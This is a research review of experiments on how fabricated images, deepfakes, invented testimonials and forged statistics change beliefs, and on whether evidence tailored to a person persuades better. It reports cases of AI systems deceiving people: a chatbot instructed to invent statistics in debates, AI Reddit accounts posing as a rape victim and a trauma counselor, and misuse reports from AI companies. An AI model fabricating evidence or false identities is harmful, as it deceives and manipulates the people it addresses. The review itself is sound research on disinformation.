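Fabricated images and videos can change what people believe, sometimes even when viewers suspect a fake. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether they persuade better than the same falsehood in plain text. Most of the research concerns fake videos of politicians. Much less research covers fake testimonials, and there seems to be no recent experiment on whether forged documents or statistics change beliefs.

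A false claim can persuade people with no evidence attached. If the group fighting the incinerator simply posts that fish are dying below another plant, some residents will believe it. The fake photograph matters only for what it adds to the claim:

effect of the fabricated item = effect(claim with the item) − effect(claim alone).

Many experiments compare a fake with a genuine video or with no message at all, so they cannot separate the effect of the forgery from the effect of the story it contains.

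### What an image or clip adds to a claim

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people in the United States 20 AI-generated pictures with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones. The fake pictures came from an online forum for images made with Midjourney, and the researchers wrote headlines to match them. Participants rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, then saw its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Later they saw every pair again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

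Average belief was 4.14 for the false headlines and 4.81 for the true ones. Each extra point of realism went with 0.36 more points of belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 more. Surprise made no difference. By the realism estimate, people believed a false headline 1.8 points more if they rated its picture 8 for realism instead of 3, which is well over twice the average gap between true and false headlines.

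But the researchers relied on participants' ratings of these properties and did not vary the properties at random. Someone may find a picture lifelike because the event in it seems plausible, and believe the headline for the same reason. A stricter test would randomly assign participants to see the same headline with a crude picture, with a lifelike picture, or alone. Guo and colleagues also left out politics and health to keep existing attitudes from affecting the answers, and used headlines about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The experiment therefore did not test whether a picture works better on people who already lean towards the claim.

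Looking carefully at the pictures may help slightly. Another 150 people, who rated their belief without first judging the pictures, believed the false headlines a little more (4.41) and the true ones about the same.

For video, an Austrian experiment comes closer to separating the fake from the claim. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 people a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip with an accurate caption. The other three groups read a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, and each saw a different video with it:

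| Video | Caption | Belief that she favors Christian refugees (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | Accurate | 3.47 |
| Same genuine clip | False | 3.87 |
| Cheapfake (her real words from other interviews, spliced in with ordinary editing) | False | 4.25 |
| Deepfake (an impersonator's voice and AI-altered lips) | False | 4.01 |

Only the cheapfake and the deepfake raised the false belief significantly above the level in the first group. But the false caption accounts for 0.40 points of the deepfake's 0.54-point increase, and the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. None of the videos changed belief in three broader false statements about the European Union and refugees.

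### Fake video against fake text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports a fall 2020 experiment on whether a deepfake can convince people of a scandal that never happened. The researchers worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make clips about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for the Democratic presidential nomination. A representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news. For some of them, the feed also included the scandal as a video, an audio clip or a text story. Others saw a comic impersonation, an ordinary attack advert or no fake news. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU, the video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video also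 made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or the attack advert did.

*You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, 2022) reports a Dutch experiment with 1,244 people in which a deepfake was likewise no more persuasive than a written version.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found the opposite in a study of 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced people's intention to vote for him, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with simple editing did as much harm as deepfakes, and a journalist's fact-check undid much or all of the damage.

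Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools. Each of the 443 participants saw one invented scandal between two true stories and said after each story whether they remembered the event. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% falsely remembered the scandal after reading it as text, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better video made with a paid service. The videos came with a headline and text, so the 8-point and 19-point increases are rough estimates of what the deepfakes added to the written claim.

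The smaller increase, from 6% to 14%, could easily be due to chance. By the usual rule of thumb, confirming it would take about 225 people in each group, but the study split 443 people among at least three formats, so each group had fewer than 150 on average. Confirming the increase from 6% to 25% takes only about 60 per group. In some cases the deepfakes reduced stated willingness to vote for Simon Harris by up to 20%, but they did not have this effect for Mary Lou McDonald. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

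### Why the answers differ

Dan's politician was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues point out, whereas Warren was a famous senator. Viewers who have never heard of a politician have no prior knowledge to weigh against a scandal, just as voters knew nothing about the invented candidates in Liu and Velez's audio adverts. Dan's result may therefore apply better to forgeries about an obscure local official than to those about a national leader.

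The experiments also used very few fakes, so one unusually good or bad clip can decide the result. Harris and McDonald were both well known in Ireland, yet the deepfakes harmed only one of them, so the story and the execution matter. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, suggest that small numbers of clips help to explain why studies of video and text reach different results.

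Another reason is that video gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake. Groh and colleagues showed 501 people 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. Participants judged 57% correctly from a transcript, 81% from audio, and 86% from video with sound. In a later experiment, participants caught 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor but 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

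Visible flaws make a video less believable even when its content is true. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 Americans an educational video about viruses. Some versions had an AI-generated face, voice, or both, and flaws from the 2023 software made the video less credible. Blurring real footage with a ghostly double image had a similar effect in their other experiments. But the flaws had little effect on how much people learned, so viewers can absorb the content of a video they trust less.

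These two effects of video pull in opposite directions. Suppose a share d of people spot a fake, that it has no effect on them, and that it moves everybody else by m points. The average effect is (1 − d) × m, and video beats text only if

m(video) ÷ m(text) > (1 − d(text)) ÷ (1 − d(video)).

If 40% of people spot the fake text and 70% spot the fake video, the video has to be twice as persuasive among the people it fools to match the text overall. If the video improves until only 40% spot it, any advantage among those people makes it more persuasive overall. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that the experiments of 2020 and 2021, which found no advantage for video, may understate what better tools can do. The 25% figure for the paid-service clip also suggests this, though it comes from a small experiment.

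### Doubted fakes can still do harm

A fake can affect even people who see through it, which the formula doesn't account for. In the Austrian experiment, people rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the genuine clip on a seven-point scale. They still adopted the false belief, and they rated von der Leyen's integrity lower (3.54, compared with 4.06 after the genuine clip). How credible people found a post did not explain whether they adopted the false belief.

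*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a larger study of the same effect. In 2021, Hameleers and colleagues showed a deepfake to some of the more than 3,000 adults they had recruited in the United States and the Netherlands. The American one made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma appeared to deliver an extreme speech against immigrants. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians fell anyway. Their political positions did not change, and Americans became no more sympathetic to the riot. A second viewing lowered opinions of Pelosi further, but most of the damage to both politicians had faded by the end of the week.

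One explanation is that an unpleasant clip leaves a bad feeling that remains after the clip is judged fake. But a perfectly consistent reasoner who only suspects a forgery would also be swayed a little, like the resident who thought the bridge report had a 50% chance of being forged.

Fakes can also alter memories of things people really saw. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 photographs and gave them an unrelated task. Depending on their group, participants then saw the same pictures, AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos of either. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed signs of climate change. People who saw edited pictures reported 1.67 times as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the same pictures again. People who saw videos of the edited pictures reported 2.05 times as many and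 were also more confident in them. Participants had no particular reason to remember these unfamiliar photographs, so memories of important events may be harder to change.

### How well can people spot fakes?

How often people recognize a fabricated image depends heavily on which software made it. In Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), *Can You Trust What You See?*, 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 photographs of the kind that appear in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were genuine, and the others were AI-generated copies of such pictures. Participants knew that some might be fake. They recognized 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, 83% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

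In other recent studies, performance at telling AI-generated images from real ones ranges from good to close to guessing. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested people on portraits from two of the leading generators as of July 2025, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports how often human observers judged such portraits correctly. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) used both everyday and more unusual scenes.

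| Pictures | Fakes correctly identified | Genuine pictures correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits (ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3) | 85% | 86% |
| Everyday scenes (*Bridging the Gap*) | 58% | 80% |
| Unusual scenes (*Bridging the Gap*) | 40% | 79% |
| Evidence photos, all six generators (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 64% |
| Evidence photos, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only (Tan and colleagues) | 48.5% | 64% |

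*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that 165 people were 54% accurate at telling real images from Midjourney ones in difficult pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Tan and colleagues slightly understate people's ability when they describe the 48.5% detection rate as indistinguishable from chance. Participants wrongly rejected 36% of the genuine photographs, and someone who called pictures fake at random at that rate would catch only 36% of the fakes. Their judgment is still a poor guide, because they accepted 64% of the genuine pictures and 51.5% of the Gemini fakes, which gives a verdict of "real" a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25. If half the pictures a person sees are fakes of this quality, a picture they judge to be real has about a 56% chance of being genuine.

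Slower answers were less accurate. The slowest fifth were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures. A real forger could also make 50 pictures and keep the best, whereas Tan and colleagues used the first picture each generator produced.

People are worse at spotting fake video when nobody has warned them. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, showed 632 Americans a video for or against an invented federal housing measure and only afterwards asked whether it might be a deepfake. Of those who had seen a deepfake, 16.4% correctly identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. Familiarity with deepfakes did not help. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the team made the fakes over a weekend on an old student laptop, by filming two researchers reading the same script and replacing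 one's face and voice with the other's.

Amacher and colleagues also found that the real and AI-generated videos changed voting intentions by similar amounts. This is weak evidence of persuasion because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If one viewer moves a point towards supporting the measure and another moves a point away, the average change by this method is one point, although the net effect is zero. Every group watched a video, so some of the change may be people answering the same question differently the second time. The real and fake versions also made identical arguments. Only the speaker was fabricated, and no viewer saw false evidence about housing.

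People's ability to spot a deepfake can depend as much on what it shows as on how well it was made. Barari and colleagues later asked participants to sort real news videos from deepfakes. Only 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Deepfakes that make modest claims are therefore much harder to detect, although they also do less damage.

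Groh and colleagues' experiment used 2023 voice software, so its 72% result probably overstates how well people would detect current voice clones.

### Testimonials, documents and statistics

A testimonial is evidence only if a real person had the experience, and readers cannot tell from the writing whether one did. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people were right 50.8% of the time when judging whether product reviews were genuine or AI-written. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to accept fake negative ones, which would make the invented nurse's complaint more believable. The study did not measure whether the reviews changed anyone's opinion of a product.

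Other work has the same limit. PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* covers a study in which people judged AI-generated answers attributed to politicians more authentic than the politicians' own. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 697 people rated false tweets by GPT-3 as true more often than false tweets by humans. It also describes a test in which AI models wrote false health articles for different demographic groups, with invented patients, invented doctors and scientific-looking citations. These articles are very close to personalized synthetic evidence, but the researchers examined what the models would produce and did not measure its effect on readers.

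Personal stories influence readers in other ways. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), AI-written stories built around people's experiences left readers with more respect and trust for those who disagreed with them than stories built around opinions did. However, about 39% of those who read the experience-based stories suspected that AI had written them, compared with 28% in the control group, and some felt cheated when they learned that it had. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that personalized stories make distant policy risks feel closer, but its participants wrote the stories themselves with AI suggestions and knew that they were hypothetical. Neither study asked readers to accept an invented witness as proof of a fact.

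A message may not need a personal story to be persuasive. Stanford (2025) reports an experiment in which people read essays supporting a policy without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The two kinds of essay were about equally persuasive, though readers credited the human essays with personal experience and the AI essays with facts and logic. The effects were largest among people who already supported the policy. This seems to conflict with the experiment described earlier, in which personalized conversations weakened people's views but did not strengthen them. Differences in format and topic may explain the difference in results.

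The closest recent evidence on documents comes from the receipts in the study by Tan and colleagues. Participants were suspicious of real and fake receipts alike. They accepted 29% of the fake ones as genuine, the third-lowest rate among the ten categories, but rejected 51% of the real ones.

The best evidence on fabricated statistics is older. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, invented graphs and studies changed beliefs about gun control and the death penalty, so there is little doubt that false figures can persuade. But humans made them, participants saw them inside a survey, and nobody compared them with the claim alone. A direct test would tell one group that asthma admissions doubled after an incinerator opened, and give another group the same sentence with a forged table of hospital figures.

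### Do people accept fakes that suit their side?

Party loyalty clearly affects whether people believe genuine videos. In the sorting task by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats believed a real recording in which Barack Obama hinted at a deal with Russia's president after the election. For a real clip of Trump urging caution over COVID-19, the figures were 81% and 58%. Republicans and Democrats differed less in how well they spotted the deepfakes. Lucas attributes the pattern to motivated reasoning, though different prior beliefs about Obama and Trump could also produce it.

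Studies conflict on whether people's existing beliefs affect how credible they find fakes. In the 2022 Dutch experiment, disinformation affected perceived credibility among people who already tended to agree with its argument, and Weikmann and colleagues cite another study in which people's views on abortion and drug legalization made deepfakes on those topics more believable. In their own experiment, however, strong opponents of immigration rated the fake videos of von der Leyen no more credible than other people did. It is unclear, though, whether a video of her welcoming refugees fit what these viewers already believed. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, they judged her more harshly than others did after the deepfake.

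In the study by Amacher and colleagues, Democrats, Republicans and independents spotted deepfakes at similar rates, between 15% and 19%. But the videos were about an invented ballot measure, which gave viewers little party interest to defend. Groh and colleagues review research which found that people are better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favor their own party, so agreeing with a headline does not simply make people gullible.

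Accepting a fake is also different from being changed by it. The deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma did the most damage among people who had supported them, because those who already disliked the two politicians had little further to fall. Opponents are the easier audience to convince that such a clip is real, as the genuine Obama recording suggests. A forger who wants to cost Pelosi votes has to convince her supporters, who have the most reason to think she would never have said it. A Dutch experiment had already addressed that problem by targeting a deepfake, in *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*

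## Does tailored fabrication beat generic disinformation?

Nobody seems to have shown that fabricated evidence tailored to a person's beliefs persuades better than one good fake shown to everybody. Four studies come closest to testing this. One aimed a deepfake at a religious group, one gave a debating chatbot personal data and permission to invent statistics, one posted AI comments on Reddit, and one collected ratings of persuasive images. Each either lacks a comparison between tailored and generic fakes or is too small to make that comparison reliably.

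### Aiming one deepfake at devout Christians

In *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Tom Dobber and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam made a five-second deepfake of a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democratic party. In a television interview he seems to say, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." In October 2019, the researchers showed 278 people either this clip or the original interview, chosen at random for Christians and non-religious people alike. They recruited extra Christians, who made up about half the sample, and treated them as the microtargeted group because the joke was about their religion.

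The deepfake lowered the politician's average rating from 4.62 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Most of the drop came from non-religious participants, who rated him 4.15 after the fake and 4.62 after the original, although the researchers had expected a larger drop among Christians. Christians rated him about 4.5 after the fake and 4.6 after the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

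The researchers then looked at the people they thought most vulnerable, Christians who prayed at home at least once a week and had voted for the CDA in the past five years. The 14 who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.72, and the 10 who saw the original rated him 5.43. The deepfake group also rated his party lower (6.07 against 7.30 on an 11-point scale). This is the only evidence in the experiment that targeting strengthened the deepfake's effect.

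The 0.71-point drop in the politician's rating is weak evidence. The researchers report a 4% probability of seeing a drop this large by chance, but they counted only changes in the direction they had predicted. Counting both directions doubles the figure to about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be zero or almost five times the average effect for the whole sample.

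The ratings of the party's other voters also suggest that chance played a part. CDA voters as a whole rated the politician almost the same after the deepfake (4.89) as after the original (4.95). If the devout ones rated him 0.71 points lower, the others must have rated him about 0.4 points higher after watching him joke about the crucifixion. Dobber and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning kept most CDA voters from thinking less of him, but that the clip was too offensive for the devout ones to explain away. That could explain unchanged ratings among the other voters, but not higher ones.

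The main problem is that everybody saw the same fake, which a larger sample would not have solved. The experiment can show whether one clip affects some people more than others, and a campaigner could use that to choose whom to send it to. Measuring the gain from tailoring would require comparing the joke's effect on devout viewers with the effect of at least one other clip, such as a faked bribe that offends people of any religion.

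The joke also did not confirm anything CDA voters believed about their politician. It was more like the photograph of dead fish sent to Owen, the angler, because it added a false claim to a value the viewer already held. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fakes that confirm what people already believe.

Some later work reads the result more strongly than the data allow. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites the experiment while arguing that microtargeting can amplify a deepfake's damage. Dobber and colleagues themselves worry more about deepfakes in general than about microtargeted ones. They point out that they had targeted only 14 people correctly, and that a malicious actor at the time would have done better to spread one discomforting deepfake widely. They saw knowing whom a fake would affect as a bigger obstacle than making it.

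### Adding personal data to invented statistics

Chatbots allow a more direct test of tailored fabrication because they can invent a different statistic for each person. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as space tourism and importing prescription drugs. Each person held four debates and read two ready-made arguments, one by a human and one by the AI. In each debate, participants defended their own opinion in an introduction, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and the model answered each one.

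The four debates differed in the model's instructions. In one, it was told only to change the person's mind. In another, it also had to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and could invent them if no real ones existed. In the third, it received the participant's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and personality scores. The fourth combined personal data with statistics, and three copies of the model discussed each reply before sending it. For a teacher who valued free expression, one copy suggested which of her concerns to address, another supplied a survey in which 62% of social media users favored content moderation, and the third wrote the reply.

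The table gives the share of people who moved towards the AI's side.

| | No personal data | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 42.7% | 34.0% |
| Real or invented statistics | 43.5% | 51.0% |

Personal data apparently helped the model that could invent statistics by 7.5 percentage points and hurt the model with only the basic instruction by 8.7 points. If accurate, these figures would mean that tailoring and fabrication strengthen each other considerably. But each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, and 7.5 points is a difference of two or three people out of 33. By the usual rule of thumb, confirming a difference of that size would take about 700 people in each group.

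The winning combination also included the private discussion among the three copies, so the improvement may come from planning rather than tailoring. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the discussion helped the model focus on one or two of the person's traits.

The paper mainly compares the combined approach, which changed 51% of people's minds, with the human-written argument, which changed 32%. These differ in much more than tailored fabrication, since the first is a live debate with an AI that has personal data, statistics and time to plan, and the second is a short text by a person. The average opinion shift was also not much smaller for the human argument, at 0.83 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.15 for the combined approach, because the human argument changed fewer minds but by larger amounts.

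Even the model without personal data was given the participant's level of agreement with the statement and a short explanation of their opinion, so it could already tailor its replies to what the person believed. The right-hand column of the table adds only demographics and personality. No participant debated a model that lied but had not been given their opinion.

The transcripts show a plausible reason why tailoring might help fabrication. In one debate about making companies disclose their effects on the climate, the model answered a participant who was in favor with figures on what disclosure would cost the companies. Someone who wants stricter climate rules may not care about that cost, so even a convincing fake figure may not persuade them. The model that had personal data but no statistics, meanwhile, spent much of each reply sympathizing and restating the participant's opinion. A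 model that knows what a person cares about and can invent a relevant fact avoids both problems. It is also cheap, at about $100 for 22,000 debates.

### Invented witnesses on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes a covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They used AI accounts to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that make them reconsider. The people in the experiment had not agreed to take part in research, so their reactions are more natural than those of paid participants.

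A computer assigned each post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models received only the post. In the personalized group, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third group, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge picked the best.

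| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

Personalization added 1.2 percentage points, but with 478 usable posts, or about 160 per group, the confidence interval for this gain runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. Confirming a gain that small would take about 16,000 posts per group. At the rate the Zurich team collected usable posts, that would have taken more than 20 years, even with only two groups.

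As in *Tailored Truths*, even the generic comments were partly tailored, because the models had read the poster's statement of their view, which on this forum normally includes the reasons for it. The experiment therefore compares replies to a person's reasons with replies that also used a guess at the person's demographics. Its result agrees with the gain of under half a point in *The Levers*, but it does not show how well the models would have done if they had ignored the posters' reasons.

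The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable than the comparison between AI groups, because nobody assigned posts to humans at random. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an argument they disliked, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

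Some of the comments included fabricated testimony, like that of the invented nurse in the incinerator example. The forum's moderators said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes 1,532 of the released comments for such identities and other persuasive tactics. But no analysis of the comments can isolate the effect of a false identity, because the researchers did not randomly assign which comments would use one. Comments with an invented witness may have replied to different kinds of posts than comments without one.

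The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The researchers said the experiment was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Other scientists are unlikely to repeat it, so the extended abstract and the released comments may remain the only evidence of this kind.

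### Pictures, donations and scams

An image generator can make a different picture for every viewer, so images seem a natural place to look for tailored evidence. For *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 28,454 images that promote 596 everyday behaviors, such as not smoking or doing yoga every morning. About half came from the AI image generator DALL-E and half from Google. They asked 2,521 Korean adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly the pictures motivated them to adopt a behavior, and to answer questionnaires about their personality, values and moral beliefs.

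People who already practiced a behavior rated its pictures 5.0 on average, compared with 4.3 among people who did not. This resembles people's tendency to find agreeable evidence more convincing, but it does not indicate that the pictures changed anyone.

Knowing a viewer's psychology helped very little in predicting their ratings. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the images without psychological information, and its predictions correlated 0.23 with the real ratings. Adding the viewer's values raised the correlation to 0.25, so the model explained about 6% of the variation in ratings instead of 5%. The researchers also trained a model to describe new images for a particular viewer, but they scored the descriptions with their prediction model instead of asking people to rate them, and they did not compare them with generic descriptions.

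The dataset contains ratings of how persuasive people found pictures, and a picture of a tired student who studied all night is not evidence. The ratings suggest that personality and values are poor predictors of which picture will persuade someone. They cannot show what would happen if a forger knew a viewer's specific reason for a view and faked a photograph that seemed to support it.

Scam emails are closer to tailored fabrication because every version is a lie. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested AI-written messages, the kind criminals use to get a particular person to open a harmful link. Participants gave 1,436 ratings of how convincing the messages were, from 0 to 100. Messages at the highest of four levels of personalization scored 7.6 points higher than those at the lowest (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 11.1), and people were also more likely to say they would open the link. Among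 those who would not open it, more personalization made people less likely to report the message and more likely to just delete it. A tailored fake could therefore circulate longer before anyone warns others about it.

The scam result is the best evidence that tailoring can make a fabrication more convincing, but it may not carry over to political or scientific claims. Personal details in a scam help make the sender seem genuine. If an email mentions a project that only colleagues should know about, the reader has a reason to trust it. A lab report on dioxins would not become more credible in this way by mentioning the reader's job, and might look suspicious. The experiment also measured participants' ratings and stated intentions, not changes in belief.

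Tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person can work worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals written for the reader, appeals written for a different sort of person, and generic appeals. Appeals written for the wrong person consistently raised the least money, while appeals written for the right person beat the generic ones in only one of the two studies. A forger who tailors evidence using inaccurate data about viewers could easily be less persuasive overall than one who uses generic evidence.

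Other recent experiments vary either personalization or whether the claims are true, but not both. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot argued for true or false conclusions, but it always had the participant's own account of the theory. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses a two-by-two design, but it crosses personalization with how warmly an AI assistant speaks, and its arguments are opinions about a fictional budget, with no factual claims. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) tests whether language models can be misused to write personalized disinformation, but not whether that disinformation persuades anyone.

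### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would test all four cells of the table in the first section and add a control group. It could follow the procedure of *The Levers*, with participants rating a proposal, such as a new incinerator, twice. Between the ratings, everyone outside the control group would see one item, and all the items would be of the same kind and length, such as one-page test reports.

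To find a strong generic fake, researchers could make 20 forged reports, test them on a separate sample, and use the one that persuades the most people, as a competent forger would. The same model should write both the tailored and generic reports, because otherwise a difference in quality between two models could look like a gain from tailoring.

Another group should receive reports that the software tailored to somebody else. Ruth might get the one made for Dana. This group and the tailored group would see the same set of reports, so any difference between the groups could come only from the match between report and reader. The study would still need the group that sees the generic fake. In the donation experiments, mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones, so using mismatched reports as the baseline would exaggerate the gain from tailoring.

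Another group should read the false claim with no report attached. The experiment would also need to cover many issues and use many more fakes than the studies of political deepfakes did. Researchers should wait until the end to ask participants whether they suspected a fake, since asking makes people suspicious.

Finding enough true evidence for the tailored group would be harder than making the fakes, because some people's reasons will have no genuine study that suitably supports or contradicts them. Researchers should record how often this happens, since it measures an advantage that forgers have over honest campaigners. They could also analyze separately the people for whom suitable true evidence exists, to see whether readers respond differently to true evidence and to fakes that fit equally well.

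The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the question it is designed to answer. As an invented example, suppose generic and tailored true reports move opinion by 4.0 and 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and generic and tailored fakes move it by 6.0 and 7.0. Tailoring adds 0.5 points to the effect of true reports and 1.0 points to the effect of fakes, so it helps the forger half a point more than the honest campaigner. The table assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

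| What the experiment should detect | Size | People in each group | People in each group after adjusting for starting attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from tailoring fakes | 1.0 | 6,300 | 1,300 |
| Gain from tailoring true evidence | 0.5 | 25,000 | 5,200 |
| Difference between the two gains | 0.5 | 50,000 | 10,300 |

The last row needs twice as many people per group as the row above it, because a difference between two gains combines the random error of four groups instead of two. A standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, would raise every figure by more than half.

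The last column uses a recent experiment to estimate how much random variation researchers can remove by asking people's opinions in advance. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared attitudes to a universal basic income among 2,566 people, about 1,150 of whom had used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view. With groups of that size, the estimate would normally have a typical error of about 0.04 standard deviations. They report an error of 0.018, which implies that their analysis removed about four fifths of the random variation. The table assumes the same reduction, but the real one would probably be smaller, because a single rating is noisier than the average of three questions that Velez and colleagues used.

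Even without any reduction in sample size, four groups of 6,300 people would total about 25,000, a third of the number who took part in *The Levers*. Testing only whether a tailored fake beats a generic one would take two groups. With the full reduction, that is about 2,600 people, fewer than took part in the conspiracy experiments with lying chatbots. More people would have to be recruited, since some fail attention checks or have no clear view to explain. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues could use only 903 of 2,082 recruits, partly because many named no conspiracy theory they believed.

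The size of such an experiment is therefore a smaller obstacle than its ethics, because it would give thousands of people false evidence designed to fit their own concerns. Participants could agree in advance to see material that might be false, but a clear warning would make them more suspicious than an ordinary viewer. Researchers could instead reveal the fakes immediately afterwards, as Dobber and colleagues did. Timm and colleagues also told participants right after their sessions that the statistics were probably false.

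Another way to limit the harm is to forge reports about an incinerator that does not exist. The software could still tailor them to participants' real opinions about dioxins, rivers and asthma, and people would be left with fewer false beliefs about real places. However, using an invented incinerator might inflate the effects, as the invented candidates probably did in Liu and Velez's experiment.

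Measuring how long the effect lasts would be difficult in any version of the experiment. To follow up after a month, researchers would have to leave participants with a false belief for that month, since telling them the truth at once would end the effect.

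## Is anyone using it, and does it work outside experiments?

Criminals already make money by sending people fabricated evidence tailored to the recipient. Governments and political groups also fabricate evidence, and some profile individuals, but there seems to be no public case of anyone forging evidence to fit one person's political beliefs. Most of the political content that AI companies have exposed attracted few real readers.

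### What an operator needs

To target real voters the way the invented campaign group targeted Ruth, Owen and Dana, an operator has to learn what each person believes, choose a claim, fabricate evidence for it, get the person to look at that evidence, and find out whether it had any effect.

With AI, the first three steps take much less work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups went from many teams of analysts to a single office, where an AI assistant helps produce thousands of investigations a month. In Bangladesh, one person used a program to write at least 300 false news stories, 1,500 headlines and 1,500 descriptions for an image generator, all favoring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024.

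Getting people to see this content is still hard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case from Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, in which one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt and six X accounts each posted one. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the tweet from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

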